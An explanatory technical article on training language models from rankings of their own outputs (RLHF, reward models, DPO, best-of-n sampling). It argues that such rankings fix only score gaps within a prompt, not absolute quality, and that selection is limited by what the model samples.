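# Rankings of a Model's Own Sampled Outputs: Why the Signal Is Relative and Limited by the Samples

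## How a model's own outputs become ranked training data

Developers often train language models on rankings of the models' own outputs. A model produces several responses to one request, people or a second model judge which are better, and training then makes responses of the preferred kind more probable. The best-known family of such methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gained wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text: imitation of example responses, training on preferences (which uses the rankings), and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

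### Prompts, responses and the policy

A language model takes a prompt, the text a user gives it, and generates a response one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Sampling a response means repeating this step until the text ends. Two samples from the same prompt usually differ. For example, one summary of an article may open with the date and another with the name of the company involved.

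The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for each prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, most of which have a probability close to zero. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. Training a policy moves probability from some responses to others.

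### Learning from demonstrations

The most direct way to train a model to respond well is to show it good responses. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a person writes a response to the prompt, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens in turn. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such responses.

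In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the target response can be better than anything the model would have produced, but a person has to write it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), a study of models trained to summarise Reddit posts, describes two other problems with imitation. The SFT objective does not distinguish between an invented fact and an unusual synonym, since both depart from the human text. It also rewards a model for putting probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones.

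According to Lambert, SFT teaches a model one specific response, token by token, while preference data compare two whole responses and so show the model both which is better and which kind to avoid.

### Sampling and ranking

For their summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons. In each one, a labeller saw a Reddit post with two summaries and chose the better one. Some summaries came from the model in training, and others came from earlier and weaker models or from the Reddit users themselves.

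Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to a much wider range of requests, such as writing a story, answering a question or rewriting a paragraph. Most of these came from customers using OpenAI's models. For each prompt, they sampled four to nine responses from their models and had a labeller rank them all. A candidate set is the group of responses to one prompt that a labeller ranks against each other. Ranking a set is an efficient way to gather comparisons, because ranking four responses gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36. However, many pairs from the same set have a response in common. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model they were training overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

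### Fitting a reward model

Training a policy takes far more judgements than people can give, so developers train a reward model, a second network that scores any response in place of the labeller. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from an SFT model. They removed the layer that produces token probabilities and trained the network to output a single number for a prompt and response together. For each pair of responses, training raises the score of the preferred one relative to the other. This method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines the probability that a labeller prefers one response to the other.

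The resulting reward model predicts a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller does. In one test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 69.6%. The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

### Updating the policy under a KL penalty

Once a reward model is trained, no person needs to read the next batch of responses. The policy samples a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Both OpenAI teams used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the algorithm. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human labels for this step.

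The score is not the whole reward. Developers subtract a cost for moving the policy away from the model it started as, usually the SFT model. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Their main runs had $\beta = 0.05$. Suppose training has made some response ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model. That response then loses $0.05 \times \log 10$, or about 0.12, from its score. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the log ratio in the formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and for that reason the cost bears the name KL penalty.

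The penalty keeps the policy's responses varied, so that training does not collapse onto one kind of text. It also keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model learned to score, which matters because a reward model is accurate only over a limited range. When the researchers weakened the penalty, labellers at first liked the summaries better and then liked them less, until higher scores went with worse summaries. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives an example from a policy pushed too far. A 28-year-old man asks on Reddit whether it is too late to take up gymnastics, and the policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

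One round consists of sampling, ranking and updating. Developers can start another by sampling from the updated policy and sending the new responses to labellers. In the InstructGPT project, though, most comparisons were between responses from SFT models, and a smaller number involved responses from policies already trained with PPO.

Both projects produced clear gains, as judged by their labellers. Labellers preferred responses from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. In the summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model about ten times as large.

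### Doing without the reward model

A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), shortens the cycle by training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived it algebraically in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

Take any set of scores and ask which policy strikes the best balance between a high score and a low KL penalty. The answer has a known form. Start with the probability that the original model gives to each response, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The same relation also works backwards. Given a policy and the model it started from, one can compute the scores for which that policy would be the best one:

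$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The last term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels. A policy therefore implies a score for each response, and the developer can fit these scores to the labellers' choices as they would fit a reward model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The push is stronger when the implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order.

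DPO keeps the KL penalty but does not sample during training. The starting model is still in the formula, and $\beta$ still sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from it. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the developer samples two responses per prompt from the starting model, has people label the better one, and then trains on that fixed set. They add that practitioners would often rather reuse a public dataset than collect a new one, in which case the starting model may not have generated the responses. On summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better.

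### Why labellers compare and do not score

Developers mostly train models on comparisons between responses, though they could instead have labellers score each response out of seven and train for high scores. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings as extra information.

People can often recognise a good result that they could not produce, whatever form their judgement takes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which nobody can demonstrate in such a body. The researchers compared pairs of video clips a second or two long, and 900 of these judgements, made in under an hour, were enough. Text is a less extreme case, but Rafailov and colleagues also note that relative judgements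 are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

Developers ask labellers to compare responses rather than score them because people compare more consistently than they score. To give a response five out of seven, a labeller needs a standard for what a five is, has to apply it consistently over time, and has to share it with every other labeller on the project. Choosing the better of two responses doesn't require such a scale. Christiano and colleagues gave this as their main reason for using comparisons, having found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

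This observation came from their own work with labellers. Their controlled experiment tested something slightly different, which was whether error-free comparisons or error-free scores made the better training signal. A program that knew the true reward replaced the human, so neither contained mistakes. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much from one situation to another. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better.

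Labellers do not agree perfectly on comparisons either. In the summarisation project, two labellers chose the same summary 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That is a usable signal, but it does not by itself show that comparisons are better than scores. Agreement also depended on which summaries were being compared. Researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when one summary came from an SFT model and the other from a human, but only about 65% of the time when both were sampled, with extra randomness, from a single policy trained with reinforcement learning. Two samples from one policy tend to be the hardest to tell apart, and training a model on rankings of its own outputs involves many such pairs.

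### Four summaries with an invented figure

Suppose a news article reports that a factory will close in March because orders have fallen. The article does not mention how many people work there. A developer samples four summaries from a model:

- Summary A gives the closure, the month and the reason in two clear sentences, and adds that 400 people will lose their jobs.
- Summary B has the same content, including the 400 jobs, in clumsier prose.
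- Summary C leaves out the reason and puts the losses at 1,200.
- Summary D leaves out both the reason and the month and puts them at 3,000.

Every summary states a figure that the article does not contain. The labeller still has to rank them, and chooses the order A, B, C, D.

On tasks where a response should use only information from the prompt, such as summarisation, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's responses and 21% of InstructGPT's. Their paper reproduces a labelling screen for a similar task, showing several short summaries of a news article about parrots. The labeller first rates each summary from 1 to 7 and answers yes-or-no questions about particular faults, then ranks the summaries, with ties allowed. The formula used to train the reward model includes only the ranking.

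The instructions for the project's final evaluations covered outputs that are untruthful in different ways. They told labellers to rank the output more likely to cause harm lower, and to mark a tie if they could not tell which it was. Under this rule, the summary with the 3,000 invented job losses might well rank last, but some other summary would still rank first.

The developer extracts six comparisons from the order A, B, C, D. A wins three of them, B two, C one and D none. The developer uses all six to train the reward model, or to train the policy directly with DPO, exactly as if A had been an excellent summary. A's first place shows only that the labeller preferred it to the other three. The comparisons also give the policy no direct evidence about a fifth summary, one with no figure in it, that the model never sampled and the labeller never read.

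## What a ranking records and what it leaves out

In the factory example, a labeller ranked four summaries that all contained an invented figure. Training converts such rankings into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt would fit the rankings equally well, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a summary is good.

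### From choices to score gaps

For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt $x$, the model assumes that

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $a$ to $b$, and $r$ is the score. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.731 and a gap of 2 gives 0.881. A gap of 5 gives 0.993, which is already so close to 1 that it is hard to estimate the size of very large gaps from labellers' choices.

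Many comparisons together record the size of the gap between responses as well as their order. If labellers choose clear summaries over clumsy ones 73% of the time, training pushes the score gap between the two kinds towards 1. If they do so 88% of the time, it pushes the gap towards 2. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one account of what this gap measures. Suppose every response has a fixed true value, and each labeller adds a personal bias to it before picking the response with the higher total. If the differences between these biases have a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly. On this account, the score is measured in units of how much labellers disagree.

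The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, and one of its uses is to rate sports teams. If the teams in two football leagues never meet, the results within each league show how far apart its teams are, but not whether the bottom team of one would beat the champions of the other. Prompts are like these separate leagues, because labellers compare a response only with other responses to the same prompt.

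### Why the level of the scores is free

The proof takes one line. Let $c(x)$ be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and add it to every score for that prompt. The gap between two responses becomes

$$\big(r(x,a) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,b) + c(x)\big) = r(x,a) - r(x,b)$$

The constant $c(x)$ is the prompt offset. If a reward model gives Summary A a score of 3 and Summary B a score of 2, it predicts that a labeller will prefer A with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. Subtracting 10 from both scores gives −7 and −8 but leaves this probability unchanged. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice, so it doesn't change either.

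A second article might have four accurate summaries that differ only in how well they read. Labellers might choose among these in the same proportions as among the factory summaries. A reward model could then score the accurate set at 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the factory set at −7, −8, −9 and −10, or swap the two sets of scores, and fit the labels equally well either way.

Even when labellers do not behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, training on their comparisons cannot determine a prompt offset, meaning a constant added to the score of every response to a prompt. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the comparisons themselves, whatever process produced them. For each pair of responses that labellers compare, there is some probability that one beats the other. They prove that training with the Bradley–Terry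 loss amounts to bringing the model's probabilities as close as possible to the real ones, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the compared pairs. A prompt offset changes none of the model's probabilities, so it has no effect on this loss.

A longer ranking has the same gap. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings by treating them as a series of choices: the labeller picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. The probability of the order A, B, C, D is

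$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} \times \frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}$$

Under the Plackett–Luce model, four candidates with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are ranked in that order with probability 0.644 × 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.313. Subtracting 10 from every score multiplies each exponential by $e^{-10}$, which cancels in each of the three fractions, so the probability stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues note that this is a well-known property of the Plackett–Luce family. Adding a fifth candidate would give the developer one more gap to estimate, but the ranking still wouldn't show the overall level of the scores.

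### The term that cancels in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model whose scores could shift, but the same information disappears from its training. The term in DPO's formula that depends only on the prompt is $\beta \log Z(x)$, where

$$Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

$Z(x)$ is the normalising term, the number that rescales the best policy's probabilities so that they add up to one. It is an average over every response the starting model could give, which makes it expensive to estimate. DPO never has to, because the term drops out of the gap between two scores:

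$$r(x,a) - r(x,b) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}$$

The cancelled term $Z(x)$ would have been informative if $r$ measured quality on one scale for all prompts, because it would be higher for prompts the starting model tends to answer well.

Suppose a model can give only two responses to a prompt, each with probability 0.5, and that $\beta = 1$. If their scores are 3 and 2, then $\log Z(x)$ is 2.62. Subtracting it from each score leaves 0.38 and −0.62, which are the scores implied by the trained DPO policy. If the scores are −7 and −8, $\log Z(x)$ is −7.38 and the implied scores are again 0.38 and −0.62. In both cases the best policy gives the first response a probability of 0.731.

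Rafailov and colleagues prove that any two sets of scores that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same best policy under the KL penalty. This is convenient for their purpose, because a policy only has to choose among responses to the same prompt. But the absolute level of the scores, which a ranking leaves out, matters to anyone who wants to know whether the policy's most likely response is good enough to use, or to compare responses to different prompts.

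### Where the zero comes from

A reward model outputs a number, and developers have to choose what a score of 0 means. At the end of training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the summaries written by Reddit users averaged 0. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT with their labellers' demonstrations, noting that the training loss does not change when all scores shift by the same amount.

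Each team chose one constant and applied it to every prompt. This sets the average score over the dataset, but not the level of the scores for any particular prompt. If the reward model scores one prompt's responses 5 points too high and another's 5 points too low, the average over both can still be 0.

Even with every prompt's level set correctly, a score above zero would mean only that a response beats the average of some human-written references of uneven quality. Stiennon and colleagues also had labellers rate summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality. Only 23% of the human-written references received a 7, compared with 45% of the summaries from their larger policy trained on comparisons. For a separate dataset of news articles, labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary that came with it.

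### Why preference data yield a win rate

Perhaps a developer could measure a policy's quality from the comparisons without using scores. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, investigate which measures the comparisons can support by themselves. In their set-up, a policy and a fixed opponent both respond to prompts drawn from a distribution, and a labeller picks the better response. The opponent can be another model, an earlier version of the policy, or a set of human-written texts.

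They require two things of any measure. First, when there is one prompt and each policy has only one possible response, the policy whose response labellers are more likely to prefer must score higher. Second, in all other cases, the measure must weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. For example, a policy that gives each of two responses half the time must receive the average of their values.

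Only one family of measures satisfies both requirements:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \text{opponent}}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $h$ is any increasing function. The first requirement sets the value of every single match, and the second makes every other value a weighted average of these. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate, the share of matches that the policy wins.

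A win rate depends on the opponent. A policy that always writes like Summary A might win 73% of its matches against one that always writes like Summary B, even though every summary from both invents the number of jobs lost. The average reward-model score is also relative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that $y$ beats $y_0$ are $r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)$. Their average is the policy's average score minus the opponent's, so averages of 3 and 2 give the same result as averages of −7 and −8. Zhang and Ranganath therefore classify average reward as a win rate with a shifted zero.

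Their theorem covers only what can be inferred from the comparisons themselves. Someone who knows from another source that the opponent's responses are good can treat a high win rate as evidence of quality. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the policy with the highest possible win rate against one opponent also has the highest possible win rate against every other, so preference data can identify the best policy without showing how good it is.

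The preference model implies that if labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they will prefer A to C 78% of the time, but real labellers' choices may not fit this pattern.

### Do the levels of trained reward models mean anything?

According to the algebra, the level of a reward model's scores on a given prompt could be arbitrary. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether it is arbitrary in practice. The task was to pool the responses to many prompts and keep the 30% with the highest scores, as a developer might when filtering training data. The level matters here because adding a constant to one prompt's scores moves all its responses up or down the pooled list.

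Their main test used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people had rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. It gave them 378 prompts with four rated responses each, so the best 30% came to 454 responses. For each prompt they also had two small language models write twelve further responses, which served as references. They scored these with the same reward model and subtracted the average from the scores of the four candidates. This keeps every ranking within a prompt and removes most of the difference in level between prompts. If that difference were noise, removing it should have helped the selection or left it about as good. Instead, all six reward models selected less helpful responses:

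| Reward model | Training data | Selected responses replaced | Change in mean helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | comparisons | 50% | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | comparisons | 50% | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | comparisons | 38% | −0.15 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 31% | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 28% | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 23% | −0.07 |

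These losses are sizeable, given that random selection would have produced a mean helpfulness of 2.83 and the original scores produced between 3.20 and 3.33. The first model in the table lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. The newly selected responses had mean ratings between 2.65 and 2.92, while those they replaced had means between 3.15 and 3.31. Subtracting the averages meant selecting fewer responses from prompts with good candidates and more from prompts with poor ones.

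The levels were therefore informative even for models trained on comparisons, whose loss does not constrain the levels. Familiarity with the test data might explain part of this for the two Skywork models, whose training data included, or may have included, data from HelpSteer or its successor, HelpSteer2. But the Tulu model lost 0.15, and its documentation shows no use of either dataset.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a similar loss on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Removing the levels lowered the pass rate of selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. All six candidates passed on 218 of the prompts and failed on 54, so on about half the prompts no ranking could have separated a pass from a failure, and any help had to come from the level. The result was weaker on a set of news summaries, with a clear loss for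 four of the six models and no detectable change for one.

The experiment does not isolate the prompt offset perfectly. The average score of the references also reflects how well the two small models handle that prompt, and using references from other models changed the size of the loss. But subtracting only part of the average did not help. When the researchers searched for the best fraction to subtract, using a separate half of the prompts each time, it was zero for every model except the Tulu one, where it was above zero in only one of the two halves.

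The levels also vary for reasons that have little to do with quality. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores but almost none of the variation in the human ratings. Responses to longer prompts tended to get lower scores, although people did not rate them clearly lower.

A fixed score is a poor cut-off for the same reason. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. The datasets have different responses and raters, so some of that shift could reflect real differences in quality.

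### Training with correct, shuffled and missing averages

To test whether training can supply the level of quality that rankings leave out, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models that differed only in what they learned about the average quality of each prompt's responses. They used ratings because a rating can teach a model both that average and how the responses differ.

The usual loss for ratings is the squared difference between the score and the rating. Averaged over the responses to one prompt, this loss is exactly the sum of two parts. The first measures errors in the gaps between responses, and the second is the squared difference between the average score and the average rating. Suppose people rate two responses 4 and 3, and the model scores them 1 and 0. The gap is correct, so the first part is zero. The scores average 0.5 and the ratings average 3.5, so the second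 part is 9.

The researchers trained three versions of the model. The first used the full loss. For the second, they shuffled the averages, so that each prompt's scores had to match the average rating of some other prompt. For the third, they dropped the second part of the loss, so the model learned only gaps, much as it would from comparisons. All versions started from the same language model and saw the same 5,239 prompts, each with four rated responses. They repeated the training five times with different random seeds, at two model sizes, and tested the results on 1,123 other prompts.

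| Model size | Gain in mean helpfulness over shuffled averages | Gain over no averages | Ranking accuracy within a prompt, correct averages | Ranking accuracy, no averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.122 | 0.095 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.111 | 0.118 | 75.3% | 76.1% |

When keeping the top 30% of a pool, the version with correct averages selected more helpful responses than either alternative with every seed. The version trained without averages was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt but selected worse responses from the pool. A developer who chose between these two by the usual test, accuracy on pairs from the same prompt, would pick the one that is worse at selecting from a pool.

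The researchers also trained models on pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, one of them with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. At the larger size, the model trained on ratings with correct averages selected responses that were 0.180 points more helpful than those the Bradley–Terry model selected. This comparison is less controlled, because the models trained on pairs also differed in how well they ranked responses within a prompt.

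Better selection has not yet led to a better policy. In a preliminary trial, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of training data twice, once using the original scores and once using scores with the prompt averages removed, then trained a policy on each selection with DPO. The two selections shared less than half of their responses, but the resulting policies were about equally good, and neither was clearly better than the starting model.

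### Why the loss does not guarantee this information

If comparisons don't determine the level of the scores, some other part of training must produce the useful levels in the Skywork and Tulu models. They most likely come from using one network to score the responses to all prompts. Sun and colleagues point out that labellers typically compare each response only once, which is far too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. The network instead has to predict scores from features of the text, and it applies what it has learned about those features to every prompt.

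Comparisons from many articles can give the score a meaningful level. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of three features: whether the summary contains an invented figure, how clear its prose is, and how long the prompt is. For many articles, one candidate has an invented figure and another does not, and labellers prefer the accurate one, so training gives invented figures a negative weight. When the model later scores the four factory summaries, which all contain an invented figure, it subtracts the same amount from each. This correctly lowers the level of the whole set, although no comparison within the set could have shown that it should be lower.

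Both responses in a comparison have the same prompt, so prompt length contributes nothing to the gap between their scores, and training on comparisons leaves its weight at its starting value. A real network does not separate features this cleanly, so changes that training makes for one purpose can also alter how the network treats long prompts. This is consistent with Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's measurements, in which score levels partly reflected quality but also varied with prompt length, though their experiments do not establish the cause.

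Rankings provide information only about features that differ between candidates for the same prompt. If every candidate for every prompt contained an invented figure, that feature would cancel in every comparison, just as prompt length does, and the labels would give the model no evidence that invented figures are bad. A developer who collects all candidates from a single policy runs this risk with any fault that appears in nearly all of that policy's outputs.

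Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently regular true reward, a network's scores approach the true values up to one additive constant. But their framework allows labellers to compare responses to different prompts, and standard datasets contain no such comparisons, so the proof doesn't show that scores learned from those datasets recover levels. The error bound that Pukdee and colleagues derive covers only differences between responses to the same prompt.

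Sun and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons across prompts. A labeller would see two prompts, each with one response, and decide which response serves its prompt better. Like matches between football leagues, enough of these comparisons would put the scores for all prompts on one scale, with one unknown constant for the whole dataset instead of one for each prompt. A developer could then tell that the factory summaries are worse than the summaries of most other articles. Adding 10 to every score would still leave every comparison unchanged, so the developer would not know which summaries, if any, were good enough to publish.

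## How the current model's samples limit what a ranking can select

A developer can use a ranking without training anything. In best-of-n sampling, they sample n summaries of the factory article, have a judge rank them and publish the winner. The published summary is always one of the samples, so if they all contain an invented figure, it does too. Training on rankings is less strictly limited. An update that favours one response also changes the probabilities of responses that were not sampled, although the evidence for the update still comes from the samples.

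### Beating a fresh sample

Suppose a developer draws 16 samples from a policy, picks the best, and then draws one more. If the judge ranks all samples by one fixed order with no ties, the chosen sample beats the new one with probability 16/17, or 94%. This is because all 17 samples come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. For n initial samples, the probability is n/(n+1).

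The winner beats a fresh sample 94% of the time whether the policy's summaries are all excellent or all useless.

Ties can only lower the win rate. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, count a tie as half a win and prove that the win rate is then at most n/(n+1). In one of their examples, a model has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. The winner's rate cannot exceed 75%, however large n is, because half of the fresh samples are also the better response and tie with it. For long texts, ties between scores are rare and the bound is close to exact. A judge who only marks each response as a pass or a fail produces many more ties. If all 17 summaries fail, they all tie, and the win rate falls from 94% to 50%.

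### The chance of drawing a good response

Whether the winner is any good depends on the success probability p, the chance that one sample meets the standard for its prompt. All n samples fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Success probability p | Chance of at least one success in 16 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 29 |
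| 1% | 15% | 299 |
| 0.08% | 1.3% | about 3,700 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | about 3 million |

At p = 1%, every candidate fails in 85% of the sets, and the ranking still places one of them first. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a procedure that keeps sampling until a response passes a threshold. It takes 1/p draws on average, which is 100 at p = 1% and 1,250 at p = 0.08%. A 95% chance of success takes about three times as many draws.

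The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so using it with a success rate averaged over prompts can give the wrong result. Suppose 1% of a policy's samples succeed across a whole dataset. If p is 1% on every prompt, drawing 16 samples per prompt finds a success on 15% of prompts. If the policy instead always succeeds on 1% of prompts and never on the others, drawing 16 samples per prompt finds a success on only that 1%, the same as drawing one.

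Drawing more samples also gives an imperfect reward model more chances to select a bad response. Suppose it gives its highest scores to a kind of bad response that makes up 0.1% of the policy's output. A set of 16 samples includes such a response 1.6% of the time, but a set of 3,700 includes one more than 97% of the time, and best-of-n then selects it. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. One part of the bound shrinks as n grows, because the set is more likely to contain a good response, while the other grows with the square root of n, in proportion to the reward model's typical error. In the paper's experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's scores for the selected answers kept rising.

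They also propose an algorithm that limits how strongly selection can favour rare, high-scoring responses. Its guarantee does not get worse as n grows, though it still depends on how often the starting model produces good responses.

### Selection as reweighting

Choosing the best of n samples gives a new distribution over responses. A response can be chosen only if it is sampled, so its probability under this distribution is at most n times its probability in a single draw. With 16 samples, a one-in-a-million response has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of being chosen.

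*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that when there are no ties, the multiplier is exactly $nQ^{n-1}$, where $Q$ is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given response. For n = 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for the very best responses and about 0.0005 for a response in the middle of the range.

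This reweighting is an efficient way to win comparisons. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the starting model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.84 for n = 16. Earlier papers had treated this bound as the exact value. When there are no ties, Gui and colleagues find that no other distribution at the same KL divergence has a win rate more than one percentage point higher. Their comparison covers policies that win by moving probability among responses the starting model can already produce. The target of training with a KL penalty is also a policy of this kind.

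### What a KL penalty makes optimal

Averaged over a policy's responses to one prompt, the KL-penalised reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The policy that maximises it is the one DPO relies on, the starting distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

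DPO's rearrangement of this formula, $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, also shows why no other policy does better. Put it in place of $r$ in the formula for $J$, and the two terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

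Sampling can also approximate this optimum without any training. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a variant of best-of-n that picks one of the n samples at random, with a preference for high scores. If the strength of that preference is fixed, the output distribution approaches the reweighted one as n grows, and the KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

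The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies each starting probability by a positive number. A response with a starting probability of zero therefore stays at zero, however high its score. A small probability can grow. Suppose one response starts at one in a million and all the others have the same, lower score. Reweighting multiplies the odds of the rare response by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is its advantage in score. To reach half the total probability, it needs $e^{\Delta/\beta} = 999{,}999$, so

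$$\Delta = \beta \ln 999{,}999 \approx 13.8\,\beta$$

The size of the required advantage depends on $\beta$. In the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, $\beta$ was 0.05, so the required advantage would be 0.69. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers would prefer a response with that advantage about 67% of the time. A modest preference would therefore be enough for the ideal policy to give half of its probability to a one-in-a-million response.

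The difficulty is finding the response. The starting model produces it once in a million samples on average, and labellers cannot compare it with anything until it appears. If the response were ten times rarer, the advantage it needs would rise by only $2.3\beta$, but the expected number of samples needed to find it would rise tenfold.

### Why probabilities are rarely zero

Language models almost never give a response a probability of exactly zero. To choose the next token, a model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, takes the exponential of each and divides by their sum. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has some chance, and so does every string of tokens. Developers can set some probabilities to exactly zero by cutting off the least likely tokens during sampling. Without such a cutoff, a good response is always possible in principle, and the limit is how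 much sampling it takes to produce one.

Even ordinary responses have tiny probabilities. If each of a response's 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of 0.0027%. But an article has many acceptable summaries, and p is their combined probability. A prompt is hard when p is small. The calculation with $13.8\beta$ also applies to a group of responses that share the same score.

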